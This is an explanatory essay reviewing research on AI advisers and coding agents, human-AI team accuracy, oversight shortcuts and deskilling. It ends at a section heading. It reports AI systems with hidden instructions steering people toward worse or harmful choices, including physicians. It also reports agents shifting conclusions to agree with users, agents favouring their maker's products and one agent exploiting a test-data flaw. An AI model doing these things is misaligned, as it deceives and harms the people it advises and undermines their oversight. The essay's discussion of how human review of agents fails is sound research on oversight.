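An experiment published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026 also gave its AI advisers secret instructions, but its aim was different from this trial's. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one option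 to be the best and three to be worse, such as a product that would lock the buyer into a subscription.

Of the three advisers, one was neutral, one had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and one had the same aim along with established influence tactics. The two misaligned advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight times. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87 and 79 percent of participants still called these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral one.

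The 38 points and the 72 points measure different things, so they don't show that honest agents have more influence than dishonest ones. The experiments differ in whether an auditor could have caught the adviser. Sabour and colleagues knew the best option, so an auditor who also knew it could compare it with the advice and see that something was wrong. In the farming conversations, the agent made accurate points in favour of a reasonable method, so an auditor reading them would not see a problem.

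Requiring honesty helps in the first case but not in the second. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models could shift people's beliefs substantially in either direction. But when the researchers instructed a model to give only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting the theory, because accuracy favours one side when the other is false. The agents in the farming trial were already instructed to be honest, and an honest agent could argue for either option.

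### Would an ordinary agent have this much influence?

The trial's agent had instructions to take a side, which ordinary agents usually don't have. Without them, an agent might set out both options fairly, especially if the user asked it to. In that respect, the 86 percent probably overstates how far a typical agent sways a typical analyst. In another respect it could be too low, because the trial's participants heard the agent's case, while a coding agent may pick an option and carry on without asking.

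An ordinary agent may also agree with its user more. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes an experiment in which three commercial agents analysed financial data to judge whether a signal could help an investor time the market. The data were identical in every run, but some instructions said that earlier research had found a real signal, and others said that timing was very unlikely to work. The first agent, which ran on the model Opus, concluded that the signal worked in 32 percent of the sceptical runs, 46 percent of the neutral ones and 61 percent of the optimistic ones. The gap between sceptical and optimistic runs was 40 points for the second agent and 53 for the third, though some of the third agent's runs exploited a flaw in the test data.

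If agents change their answers this easily to match what users tell them, an agent may agree with an analyst who states a view early, instead of offering the opposition that made 60 percent of participants switch. The analyst would still make the decision, but without the benefit of a second opinion, and might not realise that the agent's agreement was weak evidence. Any design that asks for the person's view first would carry this risk.

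The participants' background also limits the result. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. A career farm adviser would probably arrive with an opinion about yield per hectare. A programmer usually knows the shop's software better than these analysts knew the cooperative, and may hold firmer views about it. The study used only one task, with synthetic data, and no real farmers stood to lose their advice.

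Knowledge of a subject may not protect people from a model's harmful advice. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians from 42 countries work through anonymised cases. All were specialists in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each physician used the same model twice, once with hidden instructions to steer them towards correct decisions and once with hidden instructions to steer them towards harmful ones. The rate of harmful decisions was 2 percent with the first set of instructions and 49 percent with the second, and clinical experience offered no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision when the model had the harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about it.

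That experiment shows what a hostile system can do to specialists, but such a system has options that an honest one lacks. Doctors also don't always defer to AI. In an experiment with 372 Danish general practitioners, DIW Berlin's _KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest_ (2026) found that an AI diagnosis of a urinary tract infection swayed them less than an equally informative rapid test. Those doctors received a diagnosis to weigh against other evidence, while the specialists had a conversation with an AI and the analysts worked with one for an hour. People may find it easier to resist a bare verdict than a colleague-like agent that keeps explaining itself, but no experiment here compared the two directly.

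Another weakness of the trial is that Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their plan when 17 of the 50 participants had already started. Researchers register a plan to show that they did not choose their analysis after seeing the results. The late registration hardly affects the main finding, because the coin flips were still random and no reasonable choice of analysis would produce a 72-point effect if there were none. It is more of a reason for caution about the borderline results. All three researchers have ties to Anthropic, whose product they were testing, although the findings do not make it look good.

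### If both options are defensible, where is the harm?

An analyst might reasonably be unconcerned by this, because the cooperative received a competent analysis whichever way the agent leaned. People settle many decisions by habit, by what their supervisor taught them or by whichever method they used last time, and these are not obviously better guides than an agent's suggestion. The trial used coin flips to compare one lean with the other, so it doesn't show whether experts do better or worse work with an agent than without one.

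Much of this is right for a single analysis, but it is less convincing when the options reflect different priorities. Weighting by production gives large farms more influence on the result than weighting each farm equally. The cooperative's members might care strongly which is used, and the analyst they hired could have asked them. If the agent suggests one weighting and the analyst agrees without thinking it over, nobody has made that choice on the members' behalf.

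The stronger reply concerns what happens when many analysts use the same model. Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side and found that it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Five decisions with two options each allow 32 combinations. An agent with no leaning would spread its runs across them, so this one favoured particular options even without an assigned side.

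Suppose many analysts use this agent, and each follows its preference 86 percent of the time on each of the four analytical decisions, independently. Roughly 55 percent would then make all four choices the agent prefers. If the analysts had been evenly divided on every decision and chosen alone, only about 6 percent would have done so. Real analysts would not be evenly divided, and an agent without orders to argue might persuade fewer of them, so the actual increase would be smaller. But in ordinary use the agent's influence would all be in one direction, whereas under the coin flip about half the participants were pushed each way, so it cancelled out.

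This matters most where people treat agreement as evidence. When two research teams analyse the same question separately and reach the same answer, readers become more confident, partly because the teams could have made different choices. If the same model made those choices for both teams, the second study adds less evidence than it appears to. Herdagdelen and colleagues worry that AI systems' preferences could settle questions in science and policy this way, including in AI safety research.

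It is uncertain how much variety would disappear. *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (Grundl, 2026) compared agents and people on the same causal inference tasks and found that their median estimates were generally similar. Estimates also varied substantially between runs of the same models, so using the same model doesn't guarantee the same answer. But more of the human estimates were far from the middle.

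Losing those outlying results could be an improvement if most of them were mistakes. AI reviewers ranked the agents' work above the economists', and the order was the same whichever model reviewed them. This supports the view that agents bring analysts up to a decent standard. But on judgement calls, an AI reviewer could easily favour a method because it would have chosen the same one, so the ranking doesn't show whether the unusual human analyses were bad or only unusual.

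A model's habits may also serve a company's commercial interests. *The Quiet Bundling* looked at which company's software kit coding agents choose when they write a program that needs to call an AI model. It reports that Claude chose Anthropic's kit more than 80 percent of the time when free to choose, and that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, chose OpenAI's essentially every time. When told that the competitor's product was better, Codex mostly switched, while Claude mostly did not. Each program may work well and give the programmer no reason to object, but across thousands of projects the agents' preferences would decide which company gets the business. The two agents' opposite preferences also suggest that using a mix of agents would preserve some variety.

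Users can counteract a model's habits by being specific. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examines how the framing of a task can sway an agent's choice of analysis. Its original experiments deliberately gave the agents discretion. In a later medical version, the researchers stated that they wanted the total effect of an exposure on disease, and in another they added that follow-up visits and medication came after the exposure. Both hints steer an agent away from adjusting for things the exposure may have caused, which could hide part of its effect. The researchers conclude that framing may matter less when users know which analysis they want and say so. An analyst who tells the agent at the start to measure yield per hectare has made that decision, but for most decisions in the trial, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst did.

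## Do people and agents together do better than either alone?

Many tasks, unlike the farming trial, have right answers, so researchers can count how often a person, an AI system and the two together get them right. If the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, it has achieved complementarity. This is a demanding standard, because a team can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

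### How a weaker partner can help

Suppose a programmer and an agent answer the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed change will break the shop's checkout. The programmer is right 70 percent of the time and the agent 80 percent. Their errors are independent, so the programmer is equally likely to be wrong whether the agent is right or wrong.

The programmer and the agent are both right on 56 percent of the questions (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong on 6 percent (0.3 × 0.2). They disagree on the other 38 percent, and because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right. Only the agent is right on 24 percent of all questions (0.3 × 0.8), and only the programmer is right on 14 percent (0.7 × 0.2).

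The team's score depends on how the team settles those disagreements. If it always follows the agent, it scores 56 + 24 = 80 percent, and the programmer adds nothing. If it flips a coin, it gets half of the 38 points, for a total of 75 percent, which is worse than the agent alone. Picking the right side every time would give 94 percent. To improve on the agent, the programmer has to pick the right side in more than 63 percent of disagreements (24 of the 38 points).

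The table shows how this changes if the agent improves to 95 percent, or if the original pair make the same mistakes more often.

| | Only person right | Only agent right | Score with perfect selection | Disagreements to settle correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 80%, independent errors | 14% | 24% | 94% | More than 63% |
| Agent 95%, independent errors | 3.5% | 28.5% | 98.5% | More than 89% |
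| Agent 80%, more shared errors | 5% | 15% | 85% | More than 75% |

With the better agent, the programmer can add at most 3.5 points instead of 14, and has to be right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements to add anything. Although the programmer's skills haven't changed, overruling the agent is now much more likely to be a mistake.

Shared errors are harder to notice because agreement might feel like good teamwork. In the bottom row, the programmer and the agent are each as accurate as they were at first, but they disagree on only 20 percent of the questions instead of 38 percent. They are now both wrong on 15 percent of the questions, and no method of choosing between their answers can fix those.

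Real work often has more than two possible answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that in such cases a team may choose an answer that neither partner proposed at first. Discussion could therefore raise a team's score above "perfect selection", but it could also lead both partners to abandon a right answer.

### The average team, in 2024 and now

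*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Because the experiments used different scoring, it compared results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

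Teams did worse than the better partner alone when the task was to make a decision, but they did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something than on decisions. Results also depended on which partner was stronger. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reproduces the figures, teams outperformed the better partner by 0.46 when the person was stronger and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. In one decision task that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) takes from the analysis, the team was right 69 percent of the time, which was better than people alone (55 percent) but worse than the AI alone (73 percent).

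These experiments are now mostly of historical interest because they date from 2020 to 2023 and typically tested AI systems that classified things and couldn't hold a conversation. The average loss also didn't hold throughout that period, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost all of them new to the analysis. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. When the researchers left out outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20.

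Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update tested the AI alone. The rest can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI. Comparing the team with the better of the person and the AI is also slightly unfair to the team, because when the two are closely matched, one may have scored higher by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to lag behind the newest models. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

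The update also suggests a simpler explanation for why teams had done worse at making decisions than at creating things. In the newer experiments, AI was well ahead of people on decisions, but the two were about equally good at creating things. The earlier difference may have arisen partly because people had less to add to decisions.

### Corrections that never reach the answer

The averages don't show whether people lacked useful knowledge or had it and failed to use it. Two 2026 studies tested this by separately collecting people's and a model's answers to the same questions.

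*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compares people, a model and combinations of the two on questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. The model, GPT-5-mini, got 68.9 percent right, and a majority vote of online participants got 49.9 percent. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. The best rule for choosing between their answers, based on how confident each was, got 69.3 percent, barely more than the model alone, because it hardly ever chose the human answer. The participants were not experts, and experts might have corrected more of the model's errors on the science questions.

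Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, such as recognising an agent's unsafe plan. A vote of three people was right on 62.5 percent of 3,957 questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 percent. Only the people were right on 12.7 percent, and only Sonnet on 15.5 percent. A rule that always picked the right side in these one-sided cases would have scored 78 percent overall, and one that did so more than 55 percent of the time would have beaten Sonnet.

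Teams of people and models didn't consistently do better than the better partner alone. Across 260 combinations of task, model and measure of confidence, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better partner. The people had many corrections to offer, but neither their confidence nor the model's was a reliable guide to when to use them.

Raters made more of the same mistakes as the AI when they saw its suggestions. With three candidate answers from Sonnet, and reasons for each, their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 percent. But their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on the questions Sonnet got wrong alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the others. On one set of agents' plans, unaided raters recognised 89.7 percent of the unsafe ones, compared with 81.2 percent for raters who saw suggestions. Shi and colleagues caution that these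 comparisons don't establish cause and effect. Still, the raters with suggestions resemble the bottom row of the table, about as accurate as before but wrong in more of the same places as the AI. This is a serious loss for oversight, because a reviewer is useful mainly when the AI is wrong.

### Stepping into an agent's plan

An agent's work has many steps, so a person can help or do damage at several points. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the effect of stepping in at two of these points, with 248 online participants. An agent built on GPT-3.5 first wrote a plan for an everyday task, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Participants were split into four groups. One could edit the plan, another could correct each action, a third could do both, and the last had to accept whatever the agent did. The last group shows how well the agent did alone, but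 the study had no group of people working without the agent.

The agent alone completed 54 percent of tasks correctly. The figure was 47 percent when people could edit the plan, 53 percent when they could correct the actions, and 56 percent when they could do both. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the averages conceal some clear effects on particular tasks:

- Changing currency: the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, although it could carry out only one action per step. It therefore failed every time when nobody could edit the plan. Editing raised the success rate to between 10 and 13 percent, so most people who could have fixed the fault did not.
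- Setting an alarm: the plan was already correct, and the agent alone succeeded 95 percent of the time. Success fell to 75 percent when people could edit the plan, and 82 percent when they could also correct the actions.
- Planning a trip to Japan: the plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 6 percent of the time alone and 23 percent when people could correct its actions.

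People could help only where something was wrong, and they often couldn't tell where that was. At least 79 percent of those who couldn't edit the plans trusted each of the three flawed ones. Taking part didn't make people better at judging which plans or results to trust, but it made the work more demanding. Many people will change a plan if they can, as Claude Code's users do, but their changes don't necessarily improve it.

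GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and the awkward plan format probably caused some of the damage. A current agent would presumably write more plans like the one for the alarm, which needed no editing. By the arithmetic of the worked example, people who kept editing as before would then do more harm on average. But people would still need to watch the agent carry out a good plan, because in the Japan trip example the plan was good and the agent made its mistake later.

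### Finished, correct and understood

This section has so far judged teams by how often they were right, but companies often measure output because it is easier to count. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either an AI agent or another person. The teams with an agent made 50 percent more ads per worker and wrote better text, while the all-human teams produced better images. This is good evidence that agents can raise output, but the study included no ads made by agents alone, so it doesn't show that people and agents together do better than either alone.

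A third measure is whether the person understands the result. This matters most after the task, when somebody has to fix, extend or defend the work. Two small studies of agents show that output, correctness and understanding don't always improve together.

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared a coding agent, OpenHands, with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code and answers questions in a chat. The 20 participants, mostly students, used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent. In spring 2025, each spent 40 minutes with each tool on the same type of problem: fixing a bug, adding a feature, or collecting and analysing data from the web.

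With the agent, 60 percent of participants solved their problem correctly, compared with 25 percent with Copilot. Those who succeeded spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot. Adding the agent's working time brought its total to 27.9 minutes, so it saved people effort but didn't get the work done sooner. The time comparison is uncertain because only five of 20 people succeeded with Copilot.

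The researchers chose problems that existing agents couldn't solve alone, which makes the 60 percent more impressive. People evidently contributed something, perhaps by testing the result and telling the agent what was still broken. But this is only weak evidence that people and agents do better together than either alone, because the same agent might have solved some of the problems on a second attempt, and nobody tried the problems without AI.

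Fifty-five percent of participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, a preference that just missed statistical significance. One complained that the agent had created ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. Although participants solved more problems with the agent, they tended to say they would not choose it over Copilot in future.

These participants rated their own understanding. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a data-science test that a major US software company had used in hiring. The group had five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. All had 30 minutes and the same agent, a version of Copilot that could plan and act on its own.

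The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a reasonable substitute. When the researchers gave the agent the task in a single prompt, it did this badly. It made up a label from certain columns of the data, then used the same columns to predict the label, a mistake data scientists call label leakage. For example, it might label anyone who works more than 50 hours a week as likely to leave, then use hours worked to predict that label. Such a model can reach over 90 percent accuracy without showing anything about who actually leaves.

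Ma and colleagues scored each participant's notebook, the document containing the code and results, for completeness and validity, and asked participants how their model worked. People who were more involved finished less of the task but understood their model much better. Two designers got full marks for completeness and zero for understanding, while a data scientist with a perfect score for understanding had completed an eighth of the notebook.

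The result for correctness is less clear. Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work. Notebooks from people who left the implementation to the agent earned 52 percent of the available marks for validity, compared with 62 percent for people who steered the method themselves. But the study scored only 17 notebooks for validity, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. Of the 15 notebooks with a working model, 11 contained label leakage, and none of the people who produced them noticed, including four whom the researchers classed as experts.

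Expertise helped only when people used it. The experts scored 51 percent for understanding on average, against 22 percent for the other participants, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their notebooks, but their notebooks were no better.

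The half-hour limit probably exaggerates the conflict between finishing the task and understanding it, because the company had given job applicants several days. With more time, the careful participants might have finished, and the others might have checked their work. But deadlines are part of most jobs, and a manager who saw only the notebooks at the end would have wrongly preferred the finished but unchecked ones.

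Understanding also affects what people can do next. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an online experiment, people with coding agents wrote more accurate code at first but understood it less. When they later had to extend the code, they were no more accurate than people who had worked without agents. Novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less, a gap that would be missed by measuring only the accuracy of the first submission.

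### When the person adds information, and when only error or delay

A person can improve on an agent's answer by knowing something the agent doesn't. In the shop, the programmer may remember why a colleague introduced item-by-item rounding. If nobody wrote the reason down, even a much better agent couldn't find it in the code. But if the programmer knows only what the failing test shows, the agent already has the same evidence and can probably analyse it faster.

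*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this mathematically. It treats each partner's evidence as a set of cues and measures what share of the AI's cues the person already has. A person who combined all the cues perfectly would never do worse than either partner alone. But people tend to count shared cues twice, which economists call correlation neglect. A programmer who suspects the code because of a failing test may become more confident when the agent agrees, even though the agent has only read the same test.

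In this model, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. When the paper applied the model to data from real workers, GPT-4o, the stronger AI, did better alone than with a person, while a much weaker AI was close to the point where a team would be best. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which uses a similar model, argues that when a decision should go to the AI alone depends partly on how skilled people are at using AI.

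People also notice different things than models do. In one of Xu and colleagues' deception tests, people did about as well as the model, 83.3 against 81.7 percent, because they noticed manipulation between people while the model noticed technical threats. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's errors overlapped less with people's than with those of Google's Gemini model. If the correct answer were always chosen whenever either reviewer had it, pairing Sonnet with a human vote would therefore have been more accurate than pairing it with Gemini. A second AI reviewer may thus add less to the first than a person would, even if it is more accurate than that person.

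Some teams of people and AI do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made stock decisions with advice from a language model that had seen the output of a standard ordering algorithm. They did about 10 percent better than the stronger of two alternatives, people using the algorithm without the model and the model using the algorithm without people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people improved on the AI's results even though they were much less accurate alone. They answered slightly more than a third of quiz questions correctly by themselves, while their teams reached 81.7 percent and the best AI on each team reached about three-quarters. The people contributed mainly by choosing well between the AI answers, since only 7.7 percent of final answers differed from both.

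Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this result was exploratory and the tasks may have differed in other ways. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in real coding sessions, where code written almost entirely by agents introduced security weaknesses at about 3.2 times the rate of code that developers and agents wrote together. Developers may have joined in on different kinds of work from those they left to agents, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference.

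A person mostly adds error when the agent is reliable, both see the same evidence, and the person changes the answer anyway, as with the alarm. A person who approves everything can't introduce an error, but then the agent waits for an approval that has no effect on the result. A company could find out which situation it is in by sampling tasks, recording the person's and the agent's answers before either sees the other's work, and comparing both with the joint answer. That works for sales tax totals, but not for judgement calls like the rounding rule.

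## Does supervising agents weaken the ability to supervise?

In the worked example of a programmer and an agent answering the same questions, the programmer's accuracy stayed at 70 percent as the agent improved. In practice, people keep their skills partly by using them, and an agent takes over much of the work. A programmer who only supervises may therefore become less skilled just as the agent's remaining mistakes become harder to find.

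### Bainbridge's irony of automation

This worry is much older than coding agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. A failure usually means something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than normal to take over. But skills fade without practice, and the machine now does the routine work that used to provide it.

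Suppose the shop's programmer used to fix 20 bugs a week, and an agent now fixes 19 of them. The programmer gets 5 percent of the old practice, all of it on the bug the agent couldn't fix. If the agent improves until it fails only once a month, the programmer gets even less practice, and on harder bugs. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

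The problem might also take a generation to appear. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had often run them by hand, and Bainbridge pointed out that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. Today's senior developers also learned to program before agents existed, so studies of them could find little loss of skill even if supervising agents does weaken the ability to supervise.

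A skilled operator can still be unready to take over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Researchers now call this situation awareness, which means knowing what a system is doing, why, and what it is likely to do next. People build it largely by making predictions and decisions about the system, so someone who only monitors has little chance to develop it. Even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

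Coding is usually more forgiving than flying because a programmer can stop most agents and spend an afternoon working out what happened. Bainbridge thought taking over from automation was hardest when the process could not simply be shut down. But developers can also lose track of a project over weeks. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 12 were concerned about losing their understanding of the codebase. Developers might program as well as ever but no longer know where the code does a particular task, such as calculating tax.

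### Mitchell's argument, and the shortcuts people take

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four premises:

- Agents produce more than a person can follow.
- Overseers who can't follow everything fall back on shortcuts.
- Long use of AI erodes the skills and critical thinking that oversight needs.
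- Developers train and evaluate agents partly on users' approval, so careless approval can reward agents for work that is merely easy to approve.

The evidence becomes less direct further down this list. On the amount of material, Mitchell and colleagues point to everything an agent generates: its written reasoning, tool choices, changes of plan and exchanges with other agents. Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. But supervisors can skip the parts that don't matter, so good oversight depends heavily on how they choose what to skip.

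Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents for professional work at least once a week. Most had been programming for seven years or more. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into settings and plans beforehand and into review afterwards, and when they reviewed they relied on four shortcuts:

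- Trusting the plan: the developer checks the agent's plan and assumes that the agent followed it.
- Trusting the tests: if the code passes, the developer takes it to be correct. One participant thought that with good enough tests, people could treat the code as "a complete black box".
- Eyeballing: the developer skims the agent's summary, the names of its functions or a diagram it has drawn.
- Deferring on unfamiliar ground: the developer trusts the agent because they don't know the subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit".

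The last habit is the most worrying, because it means people check least effectively where they most need an independent check. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both make the same mistakes. Relying on tests would fail in the shop example, because the test passes after either repair. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues more broadly that such tests may not suit the task or the user's expertise.

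Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as "necessary adaptations" to an impossible workload. The developers adjusted them to the stakes. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Another, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would ask how it worked.

The interviews are direct evidence that experienced people take shortcuts. They don't show how many faults get through, because nobody inspected the resulting code. They also don't show that the developers' checking had got worse, because each person was interviewed only once, in July or August 2025. Most participants gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they felt little need to watch. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Passi co-wrote both papers, so the interviews are not independent support for the position paper that cites them.

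### Three ways to miss the same fault

Mitchell and colleagues support the claim that skills erode with research on several different problems. In the shop, a new programmer who has always used an agent may never have learned to trace a rounding error. One veteran may have forgotten how, and another may still know how but approve the agent's change without looking. All three would let the same fault through, and their employer might call them all deskilled.

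But the newcomer needs teaching, the first veteran needs practice, and the second needs a reason to pay attention. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "de-skilling" only for the loss of a skill the person once had, and describes this as the easiest harm to treat in principle because the person can start practising again.

### Skills that people never learn

The best evidence on learning to program comes from a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Both groups then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

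The group with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). They were only slightly faster, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one, and had to work out the causes themselves.

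Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
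| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The table suggests that people can use AI and still learn if they keep trying to understand. But the study randomised only who had the assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners. Each group is also tiny.

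Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less participation. That is plausible, and students in *(Im)Paired Programming* did understand their code less when they used agents. But Shen and Tamkin's quiz, taken minutes after a short task, measured only what participants had learned about one library, Trio. It can't show whether a junior developer who works with agents for three years will become a worse senior developer. The participants were also told to finish as fast as possible and had no need to use Trio again.

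In other subjects, the results depend on how the AI helps. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which students who practised with GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower on later exams without it, while a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no decline. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which earlier access to an AI assistant did no detectable harm after the researchers removed it, and participants with less education did modestly better on the follow-up questions. Like the Trio trial, that experiment measured performance soon afterwards.

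### Skills that people lose

To show that someone has lost a skill, researchers need to know how well that person performed before. The best-known study with such a baseline comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had 27.6 years of experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

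The researchers looked only at the 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.009) and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

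This is direct evidence that detection got worse on days without AI, but the software may not have been the cause. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 after, including those with AI. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have differed in ways the records didn't capture. Detection also fell most at the centres that had started highest, which would happen if their earlier results had been partly luck. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind that matter most for cancer, per colonoscopy as before.

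Even if the software was responsible, three months seems too short for doctors to lose a skill they had built over decades. They may have grown used to waiting for a mark to appear, and searched less carefully on days without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. The study is usually cited as proof of lost skill, but it may mostly show reduced attention.

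A newer trial supports this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial ran from 2021 to 2025 and covered 5,013 colonoscopies. It measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a simpler measure than the one used in Poland.

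The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of patients before using the software, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the software than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland was temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days.

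The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill, however. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a final detection rate from roughly 23 to 31 percent, so the trial could have missed a modest loss. The software didn't improve their results while they had it, which suggests that they weren't relying on it much and had little to lose when it was removed. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, and without a comparison group that never used AI, their normal progress could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

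Evidence from office work and programming is much thinner. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves, as the share who used AI for regular work rose from 19.0 to 65.2 percent. The paper interprets changes in their confidence as a sign of eroding skill, but confidence is a poor substitute for a test of skill. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not notice how much skill they have lost, and that they often understate the loss when asked.

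Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. *Brainrot* (2026), another position paper, reports that AI users in this four-month study also did worse on linguistic and behavioural measures. Writing essays with a chatbot is very different from supervising an agent, however. None of this research tested how well developers could find faults without an agent after months of supervising agents, so the claim that supervision itself weakens a developer's skill remains an extrapolation.

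### Attention that lapses while the skill remains

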